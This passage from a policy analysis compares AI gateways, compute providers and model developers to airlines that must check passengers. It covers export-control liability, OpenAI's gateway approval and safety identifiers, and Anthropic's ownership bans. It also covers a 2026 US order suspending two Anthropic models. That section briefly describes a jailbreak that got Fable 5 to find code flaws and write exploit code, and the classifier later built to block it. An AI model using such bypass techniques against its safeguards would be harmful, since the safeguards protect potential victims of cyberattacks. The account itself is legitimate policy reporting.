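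### Knowledge and strict liability

The November rule applies only if a company has "knowledge", which export regulations define more broadly than everyday speech does. The term covers both certainty about a fact and awareness that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded what it had seen or deliberately avoided finding out. The regulations also use "know" and "reason to know" with the same meaning.

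Under the bureau's long-standing guidance, exporters should look for warning signs, or "red flags". If there are none, an exporter can generally accept what a customer states; otherwise, it must ask further questions before going ahead. The November rule is stricter and calls for "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company secretly owned by a parent in Shenzhen. If the data centre asks for ownership records and is fooled by a skilful forgery, it has probably not broken the rule, because it did not know who owned its customer. If it says nothing after noticing that the Shenzhen company pays the bills, a court could easily infer that it knew. If it never asks who owns its customer, the government would have to show that it deliberately avoided finding out, or rely on the duty of diligence, whose limits nobody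 has tested.

An airline would normally owe a fine in the equivalent of all three cases unless it could prove that it had taken care. With a compute provider, the government has to prove what the provider knew. That may require contracts, payment records and internal emails, whereas an arrival record is enough to show that a passenger had no visa.

Some export rules are stricter. A company that ships a controlled chip straight to China without a licence can owe a civil penalty even if it honestly believed that it needed none. The knowledge test applies to rules about how buyers will use an item, including the rental rule. There is a good argument for a gentler test for rentals, because a customer's ultimate parent company is harder to identify than a shipping destination. The drawback is that a provider may benefit from asking fewer questions, since it may then know less. The rules on deliberate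 avoidance and due diligence are meant to remove that advantage.

The Remote Access Security Act could bring the standard closer to the airline's, because its definition of remote access covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Under a negligence test, a compute provider that failed to make a reasonable check could be liable even if it had seen no warning sign. But grammatically, the quoted words describe the foreign person's access, so the negligence could be the customer's rather than the provider's. Freshfields reads the clause as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is accessing the item remotely. The bill expressly leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

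The penalties are far heavier than an airline's. For each violation, the department can impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke licences and bar the company from dealing in American exports, which could be worse than the fine for a data centre full of American chips. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

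If the data centre in the example charged an illustrative $2.50 an hour for each chip, a year's rental would come to $21.9 million. If officials treated the rental as one transaction, the maximum civil fine would be $43.8 million, equal to about 6,200 airline fines without a discount. Airline fines are small and almost automatic. A compute provider could face a much larger fine, but that depends on someone discovering the rental and proving what the provider knew.

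### Enforcement so far

There seems to be no public case of the US government penalising a compute provider for renting AI chips to the wrong customer. Before November 2026 most such rentals were lawful, and the new rule's grace period for existing services has not ended. However, Morrison Foerster note that the bureau included "contestable" statements in the rule about whether earlier deployments were legal, so some providers may face questions about past customers.

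Johnson reports that US policymakers are scrutinising a woman from the Chinese company Megaspeed as a possible Chinese government asset. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. These are allegations, and the one about the chips concerns their physical movement, which export controls already covered.

The closest precedent is a case against Microsoft under sanctions law, where civil liability does not require knowledge. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay the Treasury and Commerce departments a total of about $3.3 million. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft and its subsidiaries had supplied software and related services to blacklisted companies and to users in places including Crimea, Iran and Cuba. Many of the sales went through resellers that did not always tell Microsoft who the final customer was.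 Its screening also missed some companies owned by blacklisted parties and some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters.

Microsoft had reported the violations itself, and the Treasury did not consider them egregious. The Treasury's share of the settlement was about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, or roughly $2,200 each. An airline now owes more than three times that, before any discount, for one passenger without a visa.

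## What must gateways and resellers check before passing on a frontier model?

A gateway that passes a frontier model on to the wrong customer may lose access to it, but will rarely owe a government fine. Most of its duties come from contracts with model developers. OpenAI's rule for gateways mainly covers what customers do once they have access. Anthropic also excludes some customers in advance because of where they are or who owns them.

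### Contracts in place of fines

OpenAI's *Business terms* make its usage policies part of its agreement with each business customer, so a gateway that ignores them breaks its contract. Anthropic lets people use its services only if they comply with its usage policy and its policy on supported regions. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

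Losing access to a model can hurt a gateway far more than a fine hurts an airline. A fined airline keeps flying, but a gateway that loses GPT loses a product many of its customers came for. The developer loses revenue too, so unlike a state that fines an airline, it has a reason to hesitate before cutting off a large gateway.

States generally do not regulate gateways, and sanctions law is the main exception. An American gateway that serves a blacklisted company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who the customer was. Microsoft faced this liability for sales that it settled over in 2023. The rule is close to an airline's strict liability, but it covers only blacklisted people and companies and certain embargoed places.

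No American statute seems to impose a general duty on gateways to identify their customers, and the bills of 2026 would not do so directly. The House text of the Remote Access Security Act could lead to licences for access to models, but it does not seem to have become law. Reporting under the Cloud Security Act would be voluntary. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require resellers to check who their customers are.

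### Which services need OpenAI's approval

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), OpenAI requires approval for services such as model routers, which choose a model for each request, and AI gateways. It does not require approval for an ordinary application "solely because" the app uses its models to power its own features.

The exemption clearly covers a language-learning app that uses GPT to correct essays, but it may not cover an app whose only feature is an empty chat box and a menu of models. The maker of the second app could argue that chat is the app's feature, and OpenAI could argue that customers are reaching the model directly. The word "solely" seems to allow OpenAI to require approval in such cases.

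OpenAI once reviewed ordinary applications too. Its policy changelog records an "App Review" process in March 2022. That October, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Checking every app in advance would have become very laborious as the number of apps grew. The 2026 rule brings back advance approval only for businesses that resell access, which are far fewer and can each bring in thousands of unknown users.

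The policy contains only the approval requirement. The continuing duties on safeguards, investigations and bans come from OpenAI's announcement of the change on 21 October 2026. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they expressly grant. A reseller whose contract already allows resale can therefore argue that it may continue reselling, at least until the contract ends.

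Neither the policy nor the reports of the announcement mention passports, nationality or proof of address. A gateway could apparently satisfy the published rule without learning its customers' legal names, if it could investigate their conduct and keep banned users out. Doing that without names is hard, which is b.ai's difficulty. But the rule lets the gateway choose its method, much as carrier sanctions let the airline choose.

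OpenAI's ban on using its models to train competing ones is harder for a gateway to enforce. Customers may use GPT to test and compare models, but not to write training data, score answers for training or select training examples, whether for themselves or for someone else. The ban also applies if a customer evaluates a model legitimately and later uses the results for training. A gateway can't know at the time of a request how the customer will later use the answer. Airlines similarly can't know which visitors with valid visas will overstay, but they are rarely liable for those who do. OpenAI has not published how far a gateway would be responsible for a customer's later training.

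Huxiu also suspects OpenAI of commercial motives. Some intermediaries sell GPT at a small fraction of the official price through improperly obtained accounts, which takes business from OpenAI. Huxiu also argues that OpenAI would rather approve intermediaries than eliminate them, because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can do part of its policing. That is speculation, but the approval rule does move the work of investigating small customers from the developer to the gateway.

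The cost of identity checks matters because gateways keep little of what their customers spend. OpenRouter, one of the largest, offers more than 300 models and charges 5.5 per cent on the money customers add to their accounts. If a check cost $2, for example, a customer would have to add about $36 before the fee covered it. A small gateway might reasonably refuse hobbyists altogether or drop GPT. OpenRouter can spread the cost of compliance over more than five million developers. Stripe, the payments company that announced in August that it would buy OpenRouter, already has to verify its own customers. Approval could therefore protect large gateways from smaller competitors, as Huxiu also expects.

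### One key, many customers

An API key is a secret code that identifies the account a developer should charge. A gateway usually sends all its customers' requests with its own key, so the developer sees them all as coming from one account. If one customer asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer knows the request came through the gateway but not which customer sent it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for software developers, describes how a classifier sorts requests to the model by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. When that organisation is a gateway, all its customers lose access too.

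The gateway can avoid this by attaching a "safety identifier" to each request. This code of up to 128 characters is unique to each customer and stays the same across requests. OpenAI advises gateways to create it by hashing the customer's email address or account number. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can therefore tell that twenty suspicious requests came from the same customer without receiving the customer's email address.

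OpenAI can then delay its answer to that individual while it runs further checks, and withhold the answer if the request fails them. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the individual's identifier from its models. According to the page, these restrictions currently concern risky biological or chemical activity. OpenAI's cybersecurity documentation describes similar measures for suspicious cyber activity.

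Safety identifiers are recommended but not required. Their effectiveness also depends on the gateway, because a blocked user who can open a new account will get a new identifier. OpenAI tells its customers to prevent this, but that is difficult when an account requires only an email address, and harder when it requires only a blockchain wallet, which anyone can create for free.

The approval rule requires bans to be enforced across gateways, but the identifiers don't automatically make this possible. Suppose Ana uses the same email address at two gateways. If both hash it by the same method, they will produce the same code, and OpenAI could recognise her. If one hashes her account number instead, the codes won't match. A common method would solve this, but it would weaken her privacy, because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and find the one that matches her code.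 A gateway can prevent such guessing by adding a secret to the calculation, but then its codes no longer match anyone else's. OpenAI's public guidance does not resolve this conflict between privacy and coordinated bans.

An identifier also doesn't show whether a customer is eligible. It can distinguish Ana from another customer, but it can't show where she lives or who owns her company. It is therefore suitable for OpenAI's rule on misuse but helps little with Anthropic's rule on ownership.

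### Anthropic's ownership rule

In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels and news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. The restriction had been in place since the previous year, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). The policy that took effect on 12 November restated it, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications.

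The current policy is worded more broadly than the 2025 announcement, which gave only corporate owners as an example. According to EconoTimes's summary, the policy now also clearly covers an individual in an unsupported region who controls a company or holds a majority stake in it.

Suppose a Dubai software company wants to use Claude. A Cyprus holding company owns 60 per cent of it, and a Moscow company owns 70 per cent of the holding company. The Dubai company is barred under the control test because the Moscow company controls the holding company, which controls the Dubai company. This is so even though multiplying the shares would give the Moscow company only 42 per cent of the Dubai company (0.60 × 0.70), less than half. A checker who looked only at the first layer would see a shareholder from Cyprus and approve the Dubai company.

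Anthropic looks at ownership for two reasons. Companies controlled by authoritarian states may be unable to refuse demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. They might also use Claude's answers to improve their own models. Critics can fairly object that the rule treats every such company alike, including a game studio with no connection to the state. Anthropic answers that neither its location nor the wishes of its staff would protect a company from legal pressure. This argument is reasonable for companies with a Chinese parent, but weaker for one whose majority owner is a private individual with no other business in China.

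Anthropic's rule also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Otherwise a barred company could buy the same model from Amazon or Google. The cloud company, not Anthropic, has the customer's contract and billing details, so it is better placed to check who owns the customer.

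Compute providers now have a similar task under the November export rule, but only for the few customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, and they can charge those customers enough to cover a lawyer's time. Asking all of a gateway's small customers for ownership records would be expensive and would mostly affect eligible people, so a gateway is likely to check only some of them. It could limit the questions to those who spend a lot, sign in from an unsupported region or pay through a foreign company.

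### Buying a model from a cloud marketplace

Cloud marketplaces sell models alongside storage and computing power. In 2025 Amazon asked first-time customers for Claude on its Bedrock service to fill in a form with their company's name, website, industry, intended users and planned use, and it shared the answers with Anthropic. This gave Anthropic some information about customers who had no direct account with it, but the information was self-reported and did not include who owned the company.

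Google's terms for direct access to its Gemini models, also in 2025, limited developers to a list of available regions and allowed them to offer their own apps to the public only in those regions. Developers therefore had to check where their users were, usually by IP address.

A gateway can itself be a customer of a cloud marketplace, which puts another company between the gateway and the model's developer. EasyRouter, a gateway from the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile, describes itself as an official partner of Google Cloud and Amazon. According to Huxiu, OpenAI could require such a gateway to seek approval even if it bought GPT from a cloud company. The policy's wording supports this, since it covers any service that gives third parties direct access and makes no exception based on where the service got the model. OpenAI would still need the cloud company to identify which customers were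 reselling.

### Passports and selfies

Like Anthropic, OpenAI asks some of its direct users for identity documents. In April 2025 it began requiring API customers who wanted certain advanced models to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a person whose account OpenAI had closed couldn't immediately use the same passport to open several more.

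These checks most closely resemble those at the airline desk, but they are narrower in scope. The table shows what a gateway or developer can learn from the evidence it is most likely to have.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | Who the person is, their age and their nationality | Where they live and for whom they work |
| Internet address | Roughly where they are connecting from | Whether they are hiding their location |
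| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Who is using the account |
| Company register | Where the company is incorporated and often who its direct shareholders are | Owners further up, especially where registers are private |
| Safety identifier | That several requests came from one account | Everything about the person behind it |

An employee's passport is particularly weak evidence about a company, since a Portuguese engineer can use theirs to verify a 500-person organisation with a parent company in Shenzhen.

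The privacy objection is that users have to hand over a document and an image of their face to use software, often to an outside firm they didn't choose. If that firm is breached, they can't replace their face as they could a password. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that attackers had compromised a support contractor and might have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to dispute decisions about their age.

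Companies can reduce the risk by collecting less information about users. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT, it let adults mistaken for teens restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, so only users who disputed the prediction had to prove their age. Safety identifiers likewise let a gateway avoid sending its customers' names to OpenAI. These limits are sensible, but they work best for age and misuse. To enforce a rule about nationality or ownership, a company has to ask customers for that information.

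### Access for security and biology work

Some users who are eligible for the ordinary version of a model need help that it may refuse to give. A security researcher may have to write an attack to show that a hospital's software is vulnerable, and a biologist developing a vaccine may need details about a virus that a cautious model would withhold. Because the same answers could help a criminal, developers offer vetted access, which gives approved users a model with fewer refusals.

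Checking users became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model at that level requires stronger safeguards, which are bound to restrict some legitimate defenders too.

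OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for defenders, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI also runs a special access programme in the life sciences for organisations whose beneficial work depends on a less restricted version of its services. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective, giving chosen organisations access to a powerful model so that they can find and fix security flaws. According to its website, Anthropic has extended the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

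In each case the developer sets the criteria, examines the applicant and decides. That is faster than waiting for a government, and the developer knows best what its model can do. But the developer is a private company that may compete with the applicant or want its business. A university laboratory that OpenAI turned down could not ask a government office to reconsider, as a refused visa applicant might ask an embassy. Approval would not carry over to other developers either, so a laboratory that OpenAI approved would have to apply again to use Claude.

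Vetted access also works poorly through gateways. If a biologist approved by OpenAI sends a request through a gateway, the request includes the gateway's account and the biologist's identifier, but it may not include the approval. The simplest solution for a gateway is to send such customers back to the developer.

### When the company gets it wrong

OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policies wrongly, and promises to "work to make things right". According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when deciding whether to issue a warning, limit an account or close it. Huxiu reports that the October announcement added that OpenAI would review past restrictions if the user's behaviour, commitments or safeguards had changed enough to remove the original concern,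 but it did not explain how.

Customers of a gateway are in a weaker position than these promises suggest, because OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If the classifier mistakes a veterinary student's questions for an attempt to make a toxin, the student may show that the classifier was wrong and still be unable to use the identifier. The gateway could issue a new identifier, but this would look like letting a banned user back in, which OpenAI tells it to prevent, so the two companies would have to agree on an exception.

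The student may not know whom to ask, because OpenAI has a code instead of the student's name and the gateway did not make the decision. If the gateway forwarded OpenAI's notice and the reason for it, the customer could at least respond. The documentation describes a way to send warnings and deactivation notices about an identifier to the gateway's support staff, so a careful gateway could build an appeal process around it.

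No rule gives a wrongly blocked user the fixed compensation that a passenger can claim from an airline in the EU. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may help in some cases, because it lets people object to decisions that a computer makes alone, and ask for a human to review them, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Someone who lost a chatbot they used for recipes would probably not qualify, but a freelance programmer who lost the tool they rely on for income would have a better argument. Only individuals have this right, so a company whose account OpenAI had closed could not use it.

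Published counts would show how often developers make such mistakes if they included appeals and reversals as well as bans. A high number of bans could mean a lot of misuse, an inaccurate classifier or one person opening thousands of accounts. The share of successful appeals is more informative but still incomplete, since many wrongly blocked users will switch to another model without appealing. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Even a full count of closed accounts would miss people whom a gateway turned away at sign-up.

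## What happened when a US order barred foreign nationals from two AI models?

Gateways mostly apply rules that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote. In June 2026 the US government imposed a rule of its own, barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone on the evening of the order. The department lifted the order eighteen days later. By then the government had begun choosing which organisations could use Mythos 5 and a new OpenAI model.

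### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block requests for help with hacking and some areas of biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The warning therefore came from one of the model's own intermediaries. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models.

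On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company needed an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

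Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

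### The argument over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, which he described as making a cyber weapon operable. The administration had reluctantly imposed the control, he wrote, because Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Officials also called the control a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

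Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

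After the order ended, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic said every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

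Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it published claims that outsiders could check, and the government does not seem to have published its own assessment. The government's concern could still have been reasonable. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, so officials might have treated a small gap in those safeguards as a sign of larger ones.

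However, the order was a poor fit for the danger, because it did not bar Americans, and an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, which suggests that they chose a nationality test because export law was the quickest tool available, and that they did not much mind if Americans lost access too.

### How using a model at home can count as an export

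Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Texas chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the company has exported them to India, even if the designs never leave the building.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" here is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Anthropic described the order as covering "foreign nationals", which in everyday speech would include a Brazilian with permanent residence in Florida, although the legal term "foreign person" does not. A passport check would have wrongly excluded that person, so Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status as well.

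The rule explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. On the government's reading, a foreign researcher in San Francisco who worked with the models was receiving an export. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

It also explains why the order could reach people who had never opened an Anthropic account. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software platform, had begun offering Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, which works in five programming tools and on GitHub's website and phone app. A Polish programmer on a work visa at an Ohio bank could have used the model through Copilot, and that would have been a deemed export to Poland. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, inferred that companies might also need controls on internal tools and on automated agents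 that pass employees' requests to a restricted model.

All this assumes that using a model over the internet counts as a "release" of technology, which is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau's three opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion, and that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if the bureau could already control remote access.

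The government could answer that access leaks the technology itself, because a rival with enough questions and answers can train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggested instead that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building an attack tool. That would be a better justification for blocking those answers than for barring all foreign users.

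Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for using that rule against every foreign person. The government's best legal case was for controlling the models' weights, which customers never receive.

### Why a bar on some became a shutdown for all

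Anthropic said it disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Law firms and commentators also cited the difficulty of sorting users at such a scale and the requests that arrive through other companies' software. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions those requests.

Their inference is sound. An email address or payment card does not show citizenship, and for requests through Copilot or a gateway, Anthropic could see only the intermediary's account. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded Americans abroad while still admitting foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the order also covered.

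Even a very accurate check would have let through many foreign users. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If 50 million of them were foreign and a check wrongly cleared one in a thousand of those, 50,000 foreign users would still have had access. Anthropic also had less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown, and it had no government service for confirming users' status like the one airlines have for visas.

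Lack of time explains the loss of access on the first night better than it explains the following two weeks. Anthropic could probably have restored access for a few American companies that knew their employees' immigration status, as defence contractors often do. It does not seem to have explained publicly why it didn't. Its engineers may have thought a small service was not worth the legal risk, or its managers may have preferred to get the whole order lifted. Either way, an American law firm staffed entirely by citizens lost access to a model it could legally use.

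### How cloud companies and gateways responded

The intermediaries did not sort their users by nationality either. Amazon's cloud service posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy on Pingoru, a site that tracks service failures (*Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot.

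The web company Vercel told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. Netlify, another web company with a gateway, reported that requests were failing about six hours after users lost access, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

At GitLab, a rival of GitHub, the shutdown caused errors for customers who selected Fable 5 in the company's chat tool. The errors continued until engineers removed the model from GitLab's service, as GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records. Customers of all these companies could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

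Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic alone, and once Anthropic cut off access, the intermediaries had nobody left to check. A narrower order would have been harder for them. The law firm Steptoe suggested that international firms might have to use citizenship instead of role to decide which lawyers could use which tools.

The shutdown also cut off the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some Europeans saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. Christakis disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion piece for a privacy professionals' association, and thought the order probably reflected a security problem that needed better governance. Nothing in the published record suggests that allies were the target,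 although the order made no exception for them.

### A lawsuit and questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and interfered with the company's contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

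Legion dropped the case after access was restored, its law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court decided whether letting someone use a model is an export, and the government can make the same claim again.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask for the order's legal basis and a date for restoring access. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether Jassy's warning had led to the order. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

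Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

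### How the order ended

White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite WIRED. Security experts thought that might be impossible, and the government eventually accepted less.

On 26 June Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list at any time.

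On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining export controls. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security problems and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which are sent to an older model instead. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's cloud the same day.

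| Period in 2026 | Whom the order barred | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No one | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | All foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | All foreign persons, except those at approved organisations and Anthropic, who could use Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
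| From 1 July | No one | The general public | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

None of the published conditions required Anthropic to check nationality. The order began as a rule about who could use the models and ended with commitments about what the models would do and what Anthropic would report. The burden of caution shifted from all users to people whose harmless requests now trigger the classifier, and they lose much less.

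### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, after the government asked it to start with a limited release instead of the general launch it had planned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would clear each customer individually until the wider release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays a report by The Information. In its public notice, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part.

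The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked for the phased release. Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Altman wrote to staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release within a couple of weeks. The administration cleared the wider release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

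This came closer to a visa system than the Anthropic order did. The government examined each organisation and made the decision, and OpenAI only had to follow it. A company in that position does not need to guess who is eligible or refuse doubtful customers to protect itself.

But a visa applicant can read the requirements and apply, whereas the government does not seem to have published its criteria for access to GPT-5.6 or a way for organisations to request it. A start-up without contacts at OpenAI or in Washington had little chance of getting in. Officials could consider customers one by one because the list was short, but they could not have done so for the millions who use OpenAI's ordinary products. Altman's objection was therefore partly practical, though OpenAI also stood to lose sales while the approvals lasted.

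### Is this a licensing system?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers show their most capable models to the government before release. The executive order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the Anthropic order.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme became voluntary "in name only". The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, notes that the administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. No evidence suggests that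 this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it without published criteria.

Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, made a related complaint. He said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

Asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler testified that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A developer hearing that would reasonably treat a government request as a requirement. This weakens any defence based on the facts that the order lasted eighteen days, the GPT-5.6 preview was formally a request, and no statute requires a licence to release a model.

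Most of the critics accept government control in principle. The Center for American Progress agrees that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided that it discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Days before receiving Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block unsafe models, with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a defined process. In August the administration reportedly finished the rules for its voluntary scheme but declined to publish them.

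## What penalty would make an AI intermediary careful without making it refuse too many people?

The June order led Anthropic to cut off every user, including Americans, whom the order did not bar. A permanent rule for AI intermediaries would have to set a penalty high enough that companies find out who their customers are, but not so high that refusing every doubtful customer is safer than investigating them. Legal scholars have worked out roughly where that level lies, and studies of British landlords and banks show how private checkers behave in practice.

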